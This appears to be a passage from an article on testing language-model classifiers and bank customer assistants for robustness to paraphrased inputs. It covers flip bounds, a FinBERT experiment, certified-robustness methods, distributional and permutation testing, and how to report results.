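Suppose there are only two ways to reword a sentence. Replacing verbs moves the target by 3 units for every unit it moves the proxy, and reordering clauses moves the target by 1 unit for every 2 it moves the proxy. If the two kinds of change affect separate numbers in each model, the squared ratios are 9 and 1/4, and λ\* is the larger one, 9. A paraphrase at a proxy distance of 0.1 could then move the target's numbers by up to 0.3.

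A large movement changes the label only if it goes in the right direction. With two labels, the classifier computes a score, *w*ᵀ*e*_M(*x*) + *b*, and chooses a label by whether the score is positive or negative. Here *w* is a list of weights, scaled to length one, and *b* is a constant. The margin *γ* is the score's distance from zero. For each unit of budget, rewording can move the score by at most √Σ, where

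Σ = *w*ᵀ*J*_M*B*⁻¹*J*_Mᵀ*w*

and *B*⁻¹ is the inverse of *B*. In this simplified model, a flip is possible exactly when

*η*√Σ > *γ*

Suppose the margin in the example is 0.2 and the budget is still 0.1. If the score depends only on the numbers that verbs affect, it can move by as much as 0.3, which is enough to flip the label. If it depends only on the numbers that clause order affects, it can move by at most 0.05, so no paraphrase within the budget can flip the label, even though λ\* is still 9.

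A tester can try only a finite number of paraphrases, so the theory also gives a condition under which a failed search rules out the rest. The paraphrases must be dense enough that every point within a distance *η* − *r* of the original lies within *r* of one of them, measured by the proxy. The largest movement towards a flip that the search finds, *D*, then satisfies

(*η* − 2*r*)√Σ ≤ *D* ≤ *η*√Σ

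If *r* is a tenth of the budget and the search finds no flip, no rewording within 80% of the budget can cause one. But the search requires about 10^*q* paraphrases, ignoring constants. That is 100 for two directions of change and 10³² for the 32 directions in one of the paper's experiments. Searching only along the worst direction for the score requires far fewer paraphrases, but the tester then needs the target's internal rates of change, which suppliers of commercial models rarely provide.

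### The check on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on 190 financial sentences that FinBERT had labeled correctly, with a small sentence-embedding model as the proxy. They could build the local model from real paraphrases for 185 of the sentences, with at most 40 paraphrases per sentence. The formula predicted that a flip was possible for about 97% of these 185 sentences at the largest budgets, but the search found flips for only about 39%.

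The researchers found flips for 11% of the sentences when they tried four paraphrases of each, and for 31% when they tried 25. Part of the gap between 39% and 97% arises because the paraphrases left most of the worst direction untested. The rest arises because the formula overstates how far the score moves. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributes.

The theory was better at ranking sentences. The ratio *γ*/√Σ is the smallest budget at which the formula allows a flip. When one sentence flipped within a typical paraphrase's distance and another did not, ranking by this ratio put them in the right order about 91% of the time. A bank with access to a classifier's internals could use the ratio to decide which sentences to test first. The paper also reports a correlation across 184 sentences that flipped, which is hard to reconcile with the 39% unless the correlation included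 paraphrases beyond the search's largest budget.

The λ\* ratio was much less useful here. It was typically 30 to 110 times as large as Σ, depending on how the researchers defined the directions of change. A guarantee based on λ\* would therefore rarely certify a sentence as safe, even when the sentence was safe.

The local model assumes that rewording is smooth and that its effects are proportional to its size. In one version of the experiment, that approximation held only for proxy distances up to about 0.03, but no real paraphrase was closer than about 0.25. The model also assumes that texts close together in the proxy mean the same thing, which embeddings do not guarantee. It describes a classifier with a simple last step, not an application that searches documents, filters text and writes free-form answers.

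### Guarantees for every listed synonym

Some methods can rule out a flip for every combination of listed synonyms without trying each one. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, calculate upper limits on how fast a classifier's output can change as its input changes, and on how fast that rate can change. If the largest possible change in output is smaller than the margin, no combination of listed synonyms can change the label. They also train the classifier to keep these limits low. On one dataset, their method guaranteed a correct label for 90.7% of the texts, whichever listed synonyms replaced the original words.

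These limits were derived for only two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and CNNs, which are older and much smaller than current language models. The guarantee covers word swaps, not changes to word order or sentence structure. The list of synonyms comes from an embedding model, so "debit" and "credit" could easily be listed as synonyms.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses voting to get a guarantee for a larger model, ChatGPT-3.5. It makes 1,000 altered copies of a text, each keeping only some of the original words, and takes the model's most common answer. Suppose each copy of a 24-word text keeps six words at random. Changing one word of the text then affects only the quarter of the copies that kept it, provided that the replacements for the other words don't depend on what those words were. If 90% of the copies originally got one answer, at least 65% still will, so the vote can't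 change. Changing two words could affect 45% of the copies, which might overturn the vote.

On average, the method guaranteed the answer against changes to 1.6 words in film reviews, 3.5 in news items and 1.2 in arithmetic problems. An ordinary paraphrase of the stolen-card question changes more words than that. The guarantee applies to the voting system, which takes 1,000 model calls per text, and not to the model as people normally use it. The proof also assumes that replacements don't depend on the words they replace, but the software chooses synonyms of those words.

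Chaudhary and colleagues argue that methods that analyze a network's internals do not scale to current language models because the bounds they produce become too loose, and that many suppliers keep their models' parameters private. They conclude that practical guarantees have to be statistical. A bank can get such guarantees for a current model by random sampling, but they cover the average over a stated population of wordings, not each wording in it.

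### Distributions instead of passes

Garcia-Lorite, of the Spanish bank BBVA, and Merino, of the insurer VidaCaixa, propose in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) that firms measure how often a model gives each answer, instead of recording one pass or failure. The tester submits the same prompt *N* times to the same model with the same settings, each time in a new session. Replies with the same meaning count as one outcome. If outcome *i* occurs *n*ᵢ times, its estimated probability is *p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N*.

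The tester then rewords the prompt and repeats the process to get a second set of probabilities, *q*ᵢ. The framework compares the two sets using the total variation distance, ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|, which Priest also used to compare Jev's probabilities, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both range from 0, for the same mix of answers, to 1, for no answers in common. If the firm can assign a cost to each outcome, it can also calculate an expected loss, which works like the severity score described earlier.

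Suppose a model answers one wording of the stolen-card question correctly in 98 of 100 runs and another in 80, and answers "no more than $50" in the remaining runs of each. A test that runs each wording once will pass both 78% of the time. The distance between the two answer distributions is 0.18. With the earlier severity weight of 3 for the wrong answer, the expected loss is 0.06 for the first wording and 0.60 for the second.

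Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried this on a borrower with an income of €60,000, yearly debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt included the rules, which define medium risk as a ratio of debt payments to income between 30% and 50%. The borrower's ratio is 40%, so "medium" is correct. They put the question to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in five wordings, 100 times each at three temperatures. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording, and every wrong answer was "high risk". Telling the model to calculate or review the ratio did not solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse.

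One wording asked for the classification first and an explanation second. In some replies, the model began with "high risk", worked out the ratio and then corrected itself. The final label was right in every reply to this wording, but a program that reads only the first line would record the wrong risk level for the replies that changed. The tester should therefore count whichever label the rest of the application will use. The five wordings also differed in what they asked the model to write, so they weren't pure paraphrases, and the experiment covered only one borrower.

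This extra detail requires more runs. With 2,000 model calls, a bank can run 20 wordings 100 times each or 2,000 wordings once each. The second option is better for estimating how often customers get wrong answers, because it covers far more of the ways they write. Repeated runs are better for diagnosing a known problem, comparing two versions of the fixed instructions or watching for change. The framework suits watching for change well, since a bank can save the distribution from its original test and measure each month how far new results are from it.

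A distance measures how much the answers changed, but not whether they improved. It also depends on which answers the model happened to produce in the sampled runs. In a second experiment, the researchers asked for the best music album after telling the model that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*. At the highest temperature, 50 runs produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced eleven. A small sample can therefore miss a rare but costly answer. The researchers also note that nobody can verify through a supplier's interface that repeated runs are independent.

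### Testing whether a rewording had any effect

A difference between two sets of replies may be due to chance. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect several replies to the original prompt and the same number to the altered one. They compare the similarity among the original replies with the similarity between the original and new replies. They then shuffle all the replies between the two groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones did, the alteration probably had an effect.

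One experiment added a role to a healthcare question. Medical roles such as "doctor" made no detectable difference to the replies of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while unrelated roles such as "comedian" made a detectable difference in five of eight tests. The smaller models showed no such pattern. All these models are old, but the method needs only replies, so a bank can apply it to a current model or a whole application.

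The test can miss an effect that is too small to detect with the number of replies sampled, or one that the similarity measure doesn't capture. Rauba and colleagues compare embeddings, but a bank could score two replies as 1 if they state the same limit and 0 if they don't. The bank would also need a stricter significance threshold when testing many variants, because at the usual 5% level, 2,000 variants with no effect would produce about 100 false alarms.

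### Random sampling and active search

The same result supports different claims depending on how the tester chose the wordings:

| Result | Random sample of customers' messages | Search for failing wordings |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | The failure rate among such messages is probably below a stated limit | This search found nothing in this number of attempts |
| Some failures | An estimate of how often customers get wrong answers | Proof that these wordings fail, but no estimate of how often customers use them |

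Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that finding a failure and finding none are not equally informative. One paraphrase that keeps the meaning but flips the answer proves that the application can fail. A search that finds no such paraphrase provides evidence only about the paraphrases tested, unless they were dense enough to meet the condition above.

A bank can still estimate how often a given search finds a flip. If it runs the same search on 300 randomly chosen questions and finds none, it can be 95% confident that the search would find flips on fewer than about 1% of such questions. A better search might find flips on many more, as the FinBERT figures for 4, 25 and up to 40 paraphrases suggest, so the bank should report the search method as well as the number of attempts.

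Results from a search for failures should stay separate from results on random draws. If a tester adds 20 failures found by searching to 300 random draws that produced no failures, the combined failure rate is about 6%, but that figure doesn't measure the failure rate for any group of customers.

### A statement of results

With invented figures, a bank could report its tests like this:

> From 9 to 13 November 2026, we tested version 4.2 of the customer assistant, including its document search and filters. We drew 300 messages at random from the English-language questions about card liability that customers sent in October, with at most one per customer, and submitted each message once. Two compliance officers, working separately, found no reply that misstated the customer's rights. They also caught all 50 deliberately wrong replies that we had hidden among the real ones, though they could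 still miss subtler errors. If they missed no errors in the real replies, we can say with 95% confidence that this version would misstate those rights in reply to fewer than about 1% of such messages. Separately, we searched for wordings that cause errors by trying 40 paraphrases of each of 50 questions, and found wordings that produced a wrong answer for three of the questions. We do not know how often customers use such wordings, and there may be others that we did not find. These results do not cover other subjects or languages, or any later change to the model, instructions, documents, filters or the way customers write.
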